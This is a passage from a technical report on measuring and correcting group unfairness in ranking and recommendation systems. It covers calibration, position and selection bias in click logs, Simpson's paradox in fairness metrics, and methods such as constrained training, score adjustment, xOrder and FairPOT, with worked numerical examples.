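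Exact ties are rare, so a very small $\epsilon$ leaves too few pairs for a reliable estimate, while a large one includes pairs whose scores aren't close. Because the group's item always has the lower score, a large $\epsilon$ also lowers the result and can hide a real undervaluation. Korevaar and colleagues recommend sorting the pairs by their difference in score and using the closest $K$, with $K$ just large enough for a statistically sound test. The margin of error has to account for items that appear in several pairs. When users pay more attention to higher places, an auditor can also restrict the test to items in adjacent places, though having fewer pairs makes the result less precise.

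Every outcome test also has to measure the outcome that the decisions are meant to achieve. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, by Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, examines which versions of Becker's test are logically valid, which depends on how closely decisions follow the measured outcome. A feed that ranks posts by a weighted sum of likes, comments and reading time could fail a test based on clicks alone, even if it doesn't undervalue anyone's posts as measured by that sum.

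### A bias that overall calibration hides

Korevaar and colleagues built a synthetic case in which scores are calibrated for each type of item, but every list is biased. The case has two equally common kinds of query and two types of item. The ranker's scores ignore the kind of query. The table shows how often items with a score of 0.4 are relevant.

| | First kind of query | Second kind of query | All queries |
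|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 items | 60% | 36% | 40% |
| Type 2 items | 44% | 28% | 40% |
| Share of items that are type 1 | 1/7 | 5/7 | 3/7 |

In both kinds of query, type 1 items are relevant more often than type 2 items with the same score, so the ranker undervalues them everywhere. The right-hand column hides this because most type 1 items appear in the second kind of query, where relevance is low. Out of every six type 1 items, one appears in the first kind of query and five in the second, and (60 + 5 × 36)/6 is 40. Out of every eight type 2 items, six appear in the first kind and two in the second, and (6 × 44 + 2 × 28)/8 is also 40. The same thing happens at every other score. (An uneven mix of users can distort measures of exposure in a similar way.)

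Matched pair calibration detects the bias because it compares items within a query. When Korevaar and colleagues raised the scores of type 1 items, the measured error fell to zero and the ranking improved. But the change broke overall calibration, because type 1 items that used to score 0.4 now score higher and are still relevant only 40% of the time. The ranking improved even though this case violates the theorem's second assumption, which is mildly encouraging. At a score of 0.4, type 1 items have an advantage of 16 percentage points in one kind of query and 8 in the other.

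The boost conflicts with calibration because it depends only on an item's type. A model given the kind of query could score the four sets of items at 0.60, 0.36, 0.44 and 0.28. Those scores would be calibrated within each type, and near-tied items would be equally relevant.

We can also compare the case directly with the pairwise gap by using the paper's parameters to calculate how often a relevant item of each type ranks above an irrelevant item of the other type. This calculation assumes that one item's relevance does not depend on the other's.

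| Ranker | Relevant type 1 above irrelevant type 2 | Relevant type 2 above irrelevant type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores, which undervalue type 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Every item scored at its true relevance | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The biased ranker's pairwise gap correctly shows that type 1 does worse. Removing the bias produces a larger gap in the opposite direction, because type 1 items are relevant more often in each kind of query. Some ranker between these two has no gap but still undervalues type 1.

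### Film ratings

Korevaar and colleagues also tested their measure on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings from half a star to five stars. They trained a simple model on the earliest 80% of the ratings and used it to rank the films in the remaining 20% for each user. Each genre was a group. They counted a pair as close if its difference in score was among the smallest 1%. The results for documentaries were as follows.

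| Scores for documentaries | Matched pair result, in stars |
|---|---|
| As the model produced them | 0.278 |
| Lowered by a third of a standard deviation | 0.507 |
| Raised by a third of a standard deviation | 0.006 |
| Calibrated by genre | 0.066 |

Users rated documentaries over a quarter of a star higher than the films ranked just above them, so the model undervalued documentaries. Calibrating the scores for each genre removed about three-quarters of the error. The remaining error still exceeded the 0.016 margin of error, even though the test used the same ratings as the calibration, which gives the calibration an unrealistic advantage. The error shrank but didn't disappear for most genres, and it grew for musicals and thrillers.

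The evidence that correcting the error improves rankings is weaker. Raising the scores of documentaries moved the standard measure of ranking quality from 0.9590 to 0.9592, well within the margin of error, and no such change to any genre produced a significant improvement. The few significant changes were all declines, in the direction the theorem predicts. Raising the scores of action, adventure and comedy films, which were already too high, made the ranking worse, as did lowering the scores of dramas, which were already too low.

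### Information the ranker never used

A ranker can pass a near-tied test and still treat a group badly by ignoring information about its members. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. Suppose a bank estimates risk from postal codes alone, and Black and white applicants within each postal code default equally often. A given score then corresponds to the same default rate in both groups. But if Black applicants tend to live in areas with high default rates, the bank can refuse nearly all of them, including many whose income and credit history would have shown they were likely to repay.

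Near-tied tests miss this because they take the decision-maker's information as given. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (Hull, 2021) explains that such a test can reject the claim that someone ranks people by an accurate prediction based on some unspecified set of information. A feed that scores every *b* item at the group's average click rate makes an accurate prediction from very little information. If it also scores its *a* items accurately, the test detects no problem.

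Becker would have called the bank's policy discrimination even if nobody intended it. His definition covers an employer who turns people away because he is "ignorant of their true efficiency". Such an employer loses good workers, just as the bank loses profitable loans and a platform loses clicks when it neglects the features that would identify a group's best posts.

Engineers cannot tell from calibration figures and pairwise gaps whether such features exist. Hardt and colleagues prove that any test based only on scores, groups and outcomes will sometimes give the same answer in two situations that most people would judge differently. To find out, engineers have to add information about group *b*'s items to the model and check whether the model then distinguishes between those items better.

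## Measuring the gap from clicks

In the examples so far, click rates were known, and in most of them users looked at every item, whatever its position. A platform has to estimate click rates from a log of the items it showed, and its choice of items and their order affects what users click.

### Logs that agree with the ranker

*LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) gives the usual simple model of a click:

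$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{relevant}\mid\text{user, item})\times P(\text{examined}\mid\text{place}).$$

Users look at high positions more often than low ones, so the same item draws more clicks near the top, an effect called position bias. Suppose every list holds one item from group *a* and one from group *b*, and users would click either item 10% of the time if they looked at it. They always look at the first position and look at the second half the time. If the ranker has always put the *a* item first, the click rate in the log will be 10% for group *a* and 5% for group *b*. A model trained on this log gives the items scores of 0.10 and 0.05, which are calibrated within each group. It then puts the *a* item first again, so the click rates in the next log match its scores. A(a,b) is 1 and A(b,a) is 0, although users like the two groups equally. If the ranker had started with the *b* item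 first, the figures for the two groups would be swapped.

Position bias can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that, for the same two items, a ranker puts the *a* item first in 80% of lists, for reasons unrelated to what users want. The true accuracies are then 0.8 and 0.2, a gap of 0.6. But users tend to click the top item, so the clicked item usually ranks above the unclicked one in the log, whichever group it comes from. If users look at the lower place only one time in ten, the accuracies measured from the log are 0.98 and 0.73, a gap of only 0.25.

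The log also contains no interactions with items that the platform never shows, a problem known as selection bias or exposure bias. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) points out that the log therefore partly reflects the platform's choices and not just users' preferences. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) notes that if gender or race affects which items the system shows, the log will contain fewer interactions with some groups' items, even if users' tastes are not the cause.

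A model can be calibrated on its own log and still be wrong about items it seldom shows. Somani and colleagues show that a calibrated score stays calibrated among the selected items if the system selects by score alone. It does not if the system uses other information that helps predict the outcome, as their ad filter does. Suppose a feed shows group *b*'s posts mainly late in long sessions, after higher-scoring posts run out, and tired users click 2% of them. A model without session length as an input will score these posts at 0.02 and look calibrated, even if the same users would have clicked 5% of them at the start. No chart drawn from the log can reveal the error, because the log has almost no early showings of these posts to compare.

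Somani and colleagues, whose relevance labels also covered ads that no user saw, fitted a new correction to the ads that survived the filter. It cut the average calibration error at that stage by 60% in one region and 71% in another. The scores for those ads are therefore better calibrated, but the correction doesn't show whether the filter was right about the ads it removed.

### Correcting for position

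One common correction, inverse propensity scoring, weights each click by one over the chance that the user saw the item. A click in a place users look at 10% of the time counts as ten clicks. The estimates are correct on average if the chances are right, but they can swing widely because a click in a place users look at 1% of the time counts as a hundred. Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Loop*, report that the versions they tried for YouTube Music were unstable in training, even with capped weights, and they never ran a live test.

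Many companies use a two-tower model instead. One part of the network, or tower, predicts relevance from the item's features and the other predicts the effect of its place. The log-odds of a click are the sum

$$\theta_k + \gamma_{q,d},$$

where $\theta_k$ belongs to place $k$ and $\gamma_{q,d}$ to item $d$ for query $q$. Engineers train both towers together and rank with the relevance tower alone.

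*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) examines when this works. In the log where the *a* item always came first, two explanations fit the clicks perfectly. Either the two items are equally good and second place lowers the log-odds by 0.75, or place has no effect and the *b* item is worse by 0.75. More generally, if each item appears in only one place, moving any amount from $\theta_k$ to the relevance of the items shown in place $k$ leaves the predicted clicks unchanged.

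Swapping items between positions lets a model separate relevance from the effect of position. Not every item has to appear in every position, as long as the positions form a connected chain in which some item appears in both positions at each link. Hager and colleagues prove that a model can also separate the two without swaps if similar items appear in different positions and the relevance tower varies smoothly with the features. That condition is least likely to hold where it matters most for fairness, because if one group's items differ from the rest and nearly always rank low, the log contains few similar items in high positions.

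Even with enough overlap, the old ranker can distort the result. Hager and colleagues show that it has no effect if the model can represent users' behaviour exactly, but no real model can. When the model's errors are correlated with where the old ranker placed items, training shifts the estimates to compensate. Such a correlation can arise if the old ranker used business rules that the new model lacks. They advise engineers to check whether prediction errors vary with placement, and to collect some randomised data if they can.

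Results on real systems are mixed. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, recall that in the original experiments on a large set of search logs from Baidu, the Chinese search engine, none of four corrections beat a method that ignored position bias. A newer proposal, *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025), uses the part of each item's rank that a first-stage model cannot explain, instead of estimating how likely users are to look at each position. It reports better results than earlier corrections on benchmark and industrial data. But *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) notes that even when engineers can measure how much bias remains in a model, current methods cannot predict how much it will harm the ranking in use.

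Ranganathan and colleagues tested a tower for position and device type on the YouTube Music homepage for two weeks, with millions of visitors a day. The least-shown fifth of items received 9.2% more impressions, and engagement with music new to the listener rose by 4.7%. Overall engagement did not change significantly, but engagement with releases less than a week old fell by 3.4%. New releases by popular artists had benefited from the bias, and removing it gave the model no new information about other new releases.

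The tower also affected calibration. A score without the position term estimates how appealing an item is in a standard position, not the rate at which users click it where it appears. Predicted click rates on YouTube Music became flatter, and the components that relied on them needed retuning. A platform that corrects for position therefore has to decide which click rate its scores should match.

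Reweighting cannot supply clicks on items that nobody saw, so the platform has to show those items to get clicks on them. Ranganathan and colleagues added a component that estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and they boosted items with uncertain predictions. Engagement with the newest releases rose by 7.8%. But it had already risen by 5.3% when they added the component without using its output, an effect they cannot fully explain, so the boost itself may have contributed little. With a plain boost for recent releases, impressions jumped but returned to normal within days, as other parts of the system reacted to all the showings without clicks.

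### Randomised pairs

To measure pairwise fairness, Beutel and colleagues avoid most of these problems by running a small experiment on live traffic:

1. The system sets aside a small percentage of queries.
2. For each one, it draws two items at random from the candidates that retrieval returned.
3. It shows them in the second and third places, in random order.
4. If the user clicks one of the two, the system records the query, the pair, the clicked item and what the user did next, such as how long they stayed. Most pairs get no click and drop out.
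5. Analysts sort the later engagement into buckets (the paper's charts use four) and count how often the ranker prefers the clicked item, separately for each combination of groups.

Randomising which of the two items users see first prevents clicks caused by the ranker's own ordering from raising its measured accuracy. In the example where position bias reduced the gap to a quarter, randomised pairs would recover the true accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2. Items that normally rank too low to be seen can also receive clicks. Because the recorded pairs do not depend on any one ranker's order, engineers can use them to evaluate a new model before any user sees its rankings.

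The drawback is that users in the experiment see two random candidates where they would normally see some of the best ones. Measuring the gap for a small group also takes many of these queries. Suppose a group makes up 0.2% of the candidates, about the same as the share of all items in Google's subgroup, and users click 2% of randomly chosen candidates. A million experimental queries would produce about 4,000 pairs with one item from the group and one from outside it, and about 160 of those pairs would get a click. With accuracies around 0.7, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.07. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 50 million queries, and measuring the gap in each engagement bucket would take even more. Deliberately drawing one item from each group would require fewer queries, but the system would need each item's group when it builds the list, and Google knew the group for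 only a small percentage of items.

Like pairwise accuracy, the experiment doesn't detect bias in retrieval, and it may even make a biased system look fair. If retrieval returns only the best of group *b*'s items, those items will tend to rank high, and group *b* will seem to do well.

The experiment also cannot show what the user would have done with the unclicked item. If someone clicks a sensational headline, leaves after two seconds and never opens the long article beside it, the pair counts against a ranker that scored the article higher. The buckets only ensure that analysts compare this click with other brief visits.

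### When every user and the average disagree

Because each query has at most one clicked item, analysts have to pool results over many users. Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, show that pooling can reverse the conclusion. They compare the exposure of relevant items from two groups, where exposure is any chosen function of an item's position in the list. By "user" they mean a user at a particular moment, which is a query in this report's terms.

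In their example, the relevant items of the Orange group rank below those of the Blue group for every user. Yet the average place across users is 4.3 for Orange's items and 4.7 for Blue's, so Orange seems to do better. The following places, in lists of eight items, produce those averages.

| | Blue's relevant items | Orange's relevant items |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent user | place 1 | places 2 and 3 |
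| Casual user | places 6 and 7 | place 8 |
| Average | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The ranker puts all the relevant items at the top of the list for the frequent user, on whom it has plenty of data, and at the bottom for the casual user, on whom it has little. Most of Blue's relevant items are for the casual user, which lowers Blue's average even though Blue comes first in both lists.

Prost and colleagues trace the difference between the two comparisons to three quantities for each user *u*:

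- The per-user gap is the difference in average exposure between the two groups' relevant items.
- Performance is the average exposure of relevant items minus that of irrelevant ones.
- Competition is the number of relevant items from each group, $n_a$ and $n_b$. A user's only relevant item can be in first place, but three relevant items have an average place of 2 at best.

If $N_a$ and $N_b$ are the totals of $n_a$ and $n_b$ over all users, and each list has $M$ items, their theorem states that the aggregate gap is

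$$\sum_u \Big(\tfrac{1}{N_a}+\tfrac{1}{N_b}\Big)\frac{n_a n_b}{n_a+n_b}\,\text{Gap}(u)\;+\;\sum_u\Big(\tfrac{n_a}{N_a}-\tfrac{n_b}{N_b}\Big)\Big(1-\tfrac{n_a+n_b}{M}\Big)\,\text{Performance}(u).$$

The first sum adds up the per-user gaps, giving most weight to users with many relevant items from both groups. The second depends on whether one group's relevant items are concentrated among users whom the ranker serves well. In the table, with place as the measure of exposure, Orange's items rank 1.5 places lower than Blue's for each user, which makes the first sum 1.33 places. The second sum is −1.67 because most of Orange's items go to the well-served user. The total is −0.33, the difference between the two averages.

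Prost and colleagues classify Beutel and colleagues' measure as aggregate, so the same reversal can affect a pairwise gap. Each pair compares two items for the same user, but the clicks on group *a*'s items may come from different users than the clicks on group *b*'s. Suppose the accuracies A(a,b) and A(b,a) are 0.85 and 0.90 among frequent users, and 0.55 and 0.60 among casual users. Group *a* is behind by 0.05 in both. If frequent users supply 80% of the pairs in which the *a* item got the click, but 20% of those in which the *b* item did, the pooled accuracies are 0.79 and 0.66, and group *a* appears to be ahead by 0.13.

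Analysts could calculate the per-user gap directly if they knew all of each user's relevant items, but they have only one click per query, so Prost and colleagues estimate the gap by reweighting. Analysts choose user characteristics, such as country or level of activity, and divide each relevant item's weight by the share of its group's relevant items that come from users with the same characteristics. Each kind of user then counts equally in both groups. In the table, this moves Orange's average to 5.25 and Blue's to 3.75, which restores the difference of 1.5 places. If there are too many kinds of user to count separately, a model can estimate the shares.

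The method was tested on 160 simulated recommenders with different levels of noise and competition. On average, the aggregate gap differed from the true per-user gap by 4.0 percentage points, while the reweighted estimate was off by 0.9. The simulation favoured the method, though, because the model that estimated the weights had each simulated user's exact tastes as input, which a real platform can only guess at.

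Prost and colleagues also applied the method to a real recommender. For some requests, the system picked a random item and moved it near the top. They kept the moved items that satisfied users and looked up where each would have ranked without the move. One group's relevant items had lower exposure in aggregate but higher exposure after reweighting. They give no figures because the data are sensitive, and they describe the user characteristics they controlled for only as features of past behaviour and the query. The reversal depends on which characteristics they chose, so analysts who controlled for different ones might get a different answer.

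Practitioners can choose between the per-user gap and the aggregate gap. The per-user gap better shows whether the ranker prefers one group's items when items from both groups are available to the same person. But creators whose audience is mainly casual users lose exposure when the ranker serves those users badly, and only the aggregate gap includes that loss. Reporting both gaps, along with the ranker's performance for each kind of user, would show engineers whether to look for the cause in how the ranker treats items or in the data about users.

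### Readers who stop near the top

Fabris and colleagues show that giving every misplaced pair the same weight amounts to assuming that users are equally likely to visit every place, but nobody reads a feed with hundreds of candidates that way. Their alternative, DIPS, weights each misplaced pair by $F(k)$, the chance that users visit place $k$, where $k$ is the position of the wrongly favoured item. If $F$ falls off as $1/\log_2(1+k)$, a wrongly favoured item in first place counts almost six times as much as one in place 50.

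DIPS can also count ties, which are pairs of equally relevant items. The usual measures ignore these pairs, so they don't penalise a ranker that always breaks ties in favour of one group. Fabris and colleagues add a partial penalty for ties, which the analyst sets between zero and the penalty for a full mistake.

Random pairs provide little evidence about the top of the list. With 500 candidates, only about one random pair in 2,800 would have both items in the ranker's top ten. Drawing more pairs from high in the list would provide more evidence about the positions users see, but the results would no longer describe the candidates as a whole.

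In *FairPOT*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) calculate the two inter-group accuracies only from pairs in which both items score in the top part of the distribution, say the top 10%. They designed the measure for risk scores, such as those used to choose patients for screening, where doctors follow up only the highest. It has a serious weakness when a group is missing from the top altogether. There are then no pairs to compare, so Liu and colleagues set both accuracies to zero, which makes the gap zero too. In the earlier college example, where staff filled all the places after reading 556 files from the majority and none from the minority, this measure would show no gap among those files.

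Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, avoid that problem by comparing exposure instead of pairs. They give each item in the top $K$ places an exposure that rises with its score, count every other item as zero, and average over all of a group's items. A group with nothing in the top $K$ then has an average of zero. Their standard requires equal averages even when users want one group's items more than the other's, so it drops the condition that made pairwise fairness a test of how the ranker treats wanted items. Rastogi and Joachims' criterion, described earlier, keeps that condition and also covers the top of the list, because it compares the share of each group's relevant items reached at every depth.

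### Prejudice and clickbait in the clicks

All of these corrections are meant to estimate what users would click without the platform's influence. Calibration and pairwise fairness both treat those clicks as the truth about what users want.

Suppose users would enjoy the posts of both groups equally, but click 6% of group *a*'s posts and only 4% of group *b*'s because of the names above them. A score of 0.04 for group *b*'s posts is calibrated. Posts that users skip out of prejudice count as unwanted, so a ranker can place them at the bottom without lowering A(b,a). Closing the pairwise gap would help the *b* posts that users click despite the names, but not those they skip. Comparing near-tied pairs would not reveal the problem, because the outcome in that test is also a click. Randomised pairs would not reveal it either, because they remove the ranker's influence on clicks but not the users'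 prejudices.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) measured one such preference in news. Centrist users clicked articles that matched their own political stance about twice as often as random clicking would predict, and users at the extremes about 1.5 times as often. The pattern was stronger when the researchers classified articles by the stance participants perceived rather than by the source's label. An outlet whose politics few users share will therefore tend to have a low click rate, even if its reporting is good. Some of this preference is legitimate taste, but researchers can't distinguish taste from prejudice using a click log.

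Clickbait attracts clicks, so a model that predicts clicks will correctly give it a high score. Beutel and colleagues' buckets separate those clicks from the ones that led to long visits, but an item enters a bucket only after someone has clicked it. A good article with a dull headline that nobody opened is treated as an unclicked item. Somani and colleagues' relevance labels avoid this problem. A platform that used such labels for its feed would need criteria for what is worth reading, and any prejudice in those criteria would affect both standards in the same way.

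## Methods that close the gap, and what they do to calibration

When a model's scores are exact, closing the pairwise gap by reordering items loses some clicks. In the worked example, half of group *a*'s items have a click rate of 0.10 and half 0.02, while half of group *b*'s have 0.07 and half 0.01. Sorting by these rates gives an A(a,b) of 0.92 and an A(b,a) of 0.46. If each list has two items, one from each group, the reordering that loses the fewest clicks puts the 0.07 item above the 0.10 item in some of the lists that contain both, because users click the 0.10 item only slightly more often. Doing so in about 56% of those lists brings both accuracies to 0.69.

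Accuracy over all pairs with one item from each group falls from 0.74 to 0.69. If users look only at the first position, the platform loses about 6% of its clicks.

A model that scores every item at its own click rate can't produce this order, because it never scores a 0.07 item above a 0.10 item, but a less precise model can, even if it is calibrated within each group. Suppose the model scores the 0.10 items at 0.065 in 56% of lists, chosen at random, and scores the 0.02 items at 0.065 in the other 44%. Over all lists, users click 6.5% of the *a* items with that score, so the scores are calibrated within each group, and they give exactly the repaired order. But the items scored 0.065 have a click rate of 10% in some lists and 2% in others, and an auction that relied on the score would misprice both. This repair therefore conflicts with accurate scores for individual items, but not necessarily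 with group calibration.

### A penalty on unequal margins

Beutel and colleagues wanted a method that worked with the pointwise model Google already had. They keep its training loss $L$ and add a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum L \;+\; \big|\operatorname{Corr}(M, G)\big|$$

The sum runs over the ordinary click log. The correlation runs over the randomised pairs that Google collects to measure the gap, in each of which the user clicked one item and not the other. For a pair $j, j'$ with final ranking scores $s$, clicks $y$ and group labels $g$ (1 for the subgroup of interest, 0 for everything else),

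$$M = (s_j - s_{j'})(y_j - y_{j'}), \qquad G = (g_j - g_{j'})(y_j - y_{j'}).$$

The factor $y_j - y_{j'}$ is either 1 or −1, and it puts the clicked item first in each subtraction. So $M$ is the margin by which the clicked item outscores the unclicked one, and it is negative when the ranker scores the unclicked item higher. If each pair has one item from each group, $G$ is 1 when the clicked item belongs to the subgroup and −1 when it doesn't. The correlation is zero when the average margin is the same in both cases.

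The method needs group labels for the items in these pairs only during training. The model learns to score the subgroup's items differently based on their other features, then scores every item with the same formula. This suited Google, which didn't know the group of most items. Presumably the model also raises the scores of some items outside the subgroup that resemble its members, and fails to raise the scores of members that don't resemble the rest.

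The penalty can be zero while a pairwise gap remains, because it compares average margins, whereas the gap depends on how often margins are positive. In the worked example, the average margin is 0.048 when the user clicks only the *a* item and 0.004 when the user clicks only the *b* item. Adding 0.022 to every *b* score makes the two averages equal, which reduces the penalty to zero. But the *b* items, now at 0.092 and 0.032, still score between the *a* items at 0.10 and 0.02, so A(a,b) is 0.83 and A(b,a) is 0.52. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't provably achieve pairwise fairness. They chose it because it is easy to use and works well in practice, and it closed most of the gap on their live recommender.

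### Training under a constraint

The penalty as published has no setting for how much gap to tolerate. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, also at Google, provide one in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*. Writing AUC for overall pairwise accuracy, they train the model $f$ to

$$\max_f\ \text{AUC}(f) \quad\text{subject to}\quad A(i,j)-A(k,l)\le\epsilon \ \text{ for all } i\neq j,\ k\neq l.$$

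With two groups, this keeps the gap within $\epsilon$ in either direction. With more groups, the algorithm computes a weight for each. A robust version drops the limit and instead maximises the lowest of the overall accuracy and the inter-group accuracies.

Such a problem is hard to solve because training adjusts the model in small steps, but a count of correctly ordered pairs changes in jumps. The algorithm treats training as a game between two players. One player adjusts the model, using a smooth approximation to the counts. The other uses the true counts to set a weight on each constraint, and raises the weight wherever the model violates the constraint. The result is a small collection of models from which the system draws at random. Under certain assumptions, the constraints hold approximately on average over the draws.

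The repair in the worked example has the same form. One ranker always puts the 0.10 item first and has a gap of 0.46 in favour of group *a*. Another always puts the 0.07 item first and has a gap of 0.36 in favour of group *b*. Using the second ranker at random 56% of the time, and the first otherwise, balances the two gaps.

Narasimhan and colleagues compared several methods on test data. The table shows each method's overall accuracy, with the gap in parentheses. For business search, the gap is the difference between groups in how well their relevant items rank against irrelevant items from any group. For the other tasks, it is the inter-group gap. "Reweighted data" means training on pairs weighted so that both groups have the same proportion of positive labels. The score transform, from Kallus and Zhou, adjusts one group's scores after training.

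| Method | Simulated | Business search | Wikipedia comments | W3C experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness goal | 0.92 (0.28) | 0.70 (0.06) | 0.97 (0.10) | 0.53 (0.96) |
| Reweighted data | 0.92 (0.28) | 0.70 (0.06) | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.54 (0.90) |
| Score transform | 0.91 (0.12) | 0.66 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.45 (0.65) |
| Correlation penalty | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.05) | 0.95 (0.01) | 0.55 (0.09) |
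| Constrained | 0.86 (0.01) | 0.68 (0.00) | 0.96 (0.01) | 0.54 (0.10) |
| Robust | 0.86 (0.02) | 0.68 (0.07) | 0.94 (0.02) | 0.54 (0.14) |

The simulated data have 5,000 queries with 11 candidates each, one of them relevant, and about a tenth of the candidates belong to a minority group. Both groups have the same base rate, so base rates don't explain the gap of 0.28. The gap arises because different features distinguish relevant candidates in each group, and a single linear formula fits the majority. The constraint moves the formula towards the minority but lowers accuracy by 0.06. A model with a separate formula for each group might lose less accuracy.

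In the Wikipedia data, the task is to rank toxic comments above harmless ones. Annotators labelled 55% of comments containing the word "gay" as toxic, compared with 9% of the others. Reweighting alone cut the gap from 0.10 to 0.014 with no visible loss of accuracy. It had no effect on the simulated data, where the base rates were already equal.

The W3C task is to find experts on 48 topics, with 200 candidates per topic. The unconstrained model relied heavily on gender to predict expertise. It ranked a female expert above a male non-expert 99% of the time, but a male expert above a female non-expert only 3% of the time. The constraint raised overall accuracy from 0.53 to 0.54, and the correlation penalty raised it to 0.55. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting, because the fairness goal suppressed a pattern that didn't hold in new data. That is plausible, but gains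 of 0.01 or 0.02 are weak evidence when there are only 48 topics and all the accuracies are close to 0.5, the level expected by chance. The test gap of 0.10 is also ten times the limit of 0.01 set in training.

A model can satisfy a constraint on differences between groups by becoming less accurate for all of them. In the business data, which compare chains with other businesses, the constrained model brought the two groups' accuracies to 0.715 and 0.712, mostly by lowering the chains' accuracy from 0.767. The robust model left a gap but raised both accuracies, to 0.804 and 0.733. Its overall accuracy still fell because it did worse on items in neither group. The effect was stronger in the simulated data when Narasimhan and colleagues also required equality within groups.

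| Relevant candidate, irrelevant candidate | No fairness goal | Constrained | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, majority | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Majority, minority | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Minority, majority | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Minority, minority | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The robust model is better than the constrained one in every row, and its gap is no larger. Narasimhan and colleagues remark, "You get what you ask for." The robust goal looks like the better choice for a platform that cares about the people behind the items.

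All this training relies on correct group labels, which platforms often have to guess. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* reports that flipping up to half of these labels in the training data markedly increased unfairness on test data, even with methods designed to prevent unfairness. The paper proves that if a model meets its constraints for the labelled groups, no accuracy for the true groups exceeds the overall accuracy by more than $\gamma$. Here $\gamma$ bounds the share of pairs that would have to change to turn the mislabelled collection into the correct one. The paper proposes training against the worst collection of pairs within that distance. This method aims for equal accuracy on every kind of pair, which the earlier proof rules out for imperfect group-calibrated rankers when base rates differ.

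### Adjusting one group's scores afterwards

Retraining a production model is a large undertaking. Kallus and Zhou leave the model alone and pass the disadvantaged group's scores through a curve,

$$h(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha x+\beta)}}.$$

They fix $\beta$ at −2 and search for the $\alpha$ between 0 and 5 that brings the inter-group accuracies closest to equal on data with known outcomes. The curve always rises, so the order within the group stays the same.

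In the reoffending data, the best $\alpha$ was 4.70. A Black defendant whom the model gave a 50% chance of not reoffending got a new score of 0.59. The inter-group accuracies went from 0.60 and 0.81 to 0.72 each, and overall accuracy fell from 0.743 to 0.730. In the heart disease data, overall accuracy did not fall. Kallus and Zhou adjust the scores mainly to show how much distortion equality would require, and they doubt that adjusting risk scores is appropriate.

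Cui, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility*, drop the fixed curve. Their method, xOrder, takes both groups' scores and outcomes, keeps the order within each group, and decides only how to merge the two lists. It seeks the merged order that maximises

$$\text{AUC} - \lambda\,\big|A(a,b)-A(b,a)\big|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the platform would give up for a smaller gap. The choice matters because many merged orders have the same gap. In the paper's example with nine items, two orders both have a gap of zero, but one has an accuracy of 0.56 and the other 0.83.

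xOrder finds a good order without trying them all by filling in a grid. The cell in column $i$ and row $j$ holds the best merge found of the top $i$ items from *a* and the top $j$ from *b*. This merge ends with the *i*th *a* item or the *j*th *b* item, so the algorithm extends the two neighbouring merges and keeps the better one. With $\lambda=0$ this finds the most accurate order. With $\lambda$ very large, the gap on the fitted data is at most $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of positive items in the group with fewer of them, so 1,000 clicked items per group would limit the gap to 0.001. For values of $\lambda$ in between, the algorithm may miss the best order, since a partial merge that looks worse can still lead to a full order with a smaller gap.

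New items have no place in the merged list, so xOrder converts the list back into scores. If two *b* items are placed between *a* items scoring 0.8 and 0.5, they get 0.7 and 0.6. A new *b* item whose original score is halfway between those two *b* items' original scores gets 0.65. For new items, xOrder therefore also applies a rising curve to one group's scores, but the curve can take any shape.

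*Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to several groups. Group 1 can then have the advantage over group 2, group 2 over group 3, and group 3 over group 1, so there is no single disadvantaged group to raise.

In Cui and colleagues' tests on income, reoffending and hospital data, xOrder and the logistic curve brought the gap close to zero almost everywhere when the underlying model was linear. Constrained training and the correlation penalty failed to do so on the reoffending data and on one of the hospital datasets. With a boosted model, whose scores were distributed differently on new data, the logistic curve transferred poorly, while xOrder still worked well. These findings seem to conflict with the earlier table, in which constrained training usually beat the logistic curve. Each team found its own method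 best overall, so choosing one without trying several on one's own data would be rash.

For a feed, both kinds of curve have two drawbacks that those tests don't show. The system must know every item's group when it builds the list. Each curve also comes from a pooled set of items, while users see separate lists, so closing the pooled gap may leave or create a gap within individual queries.

FairPOT, a 2025 method from Liu and colleagues, moves the top share $\lambda$ of the disadvantaged group's scores towards the other group's distribution. It uses optimal transport, which for single numbers amounts to matching by rank. All other scores stay the same. In the worked example, matching the top half of group *b* would raise the 0.07 items to 0.10, tying them with group *a*'s best. With ties split at random, A(a,b) is then 0.72 and A(b,a) is 0.67. Matching all of group *b* gives 0.67 and 0.70,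 which slightly reverses the gap. Liu and colleagues report better results than earlier adjustments on public and clinical data, often with only a slight loss of accuracy.

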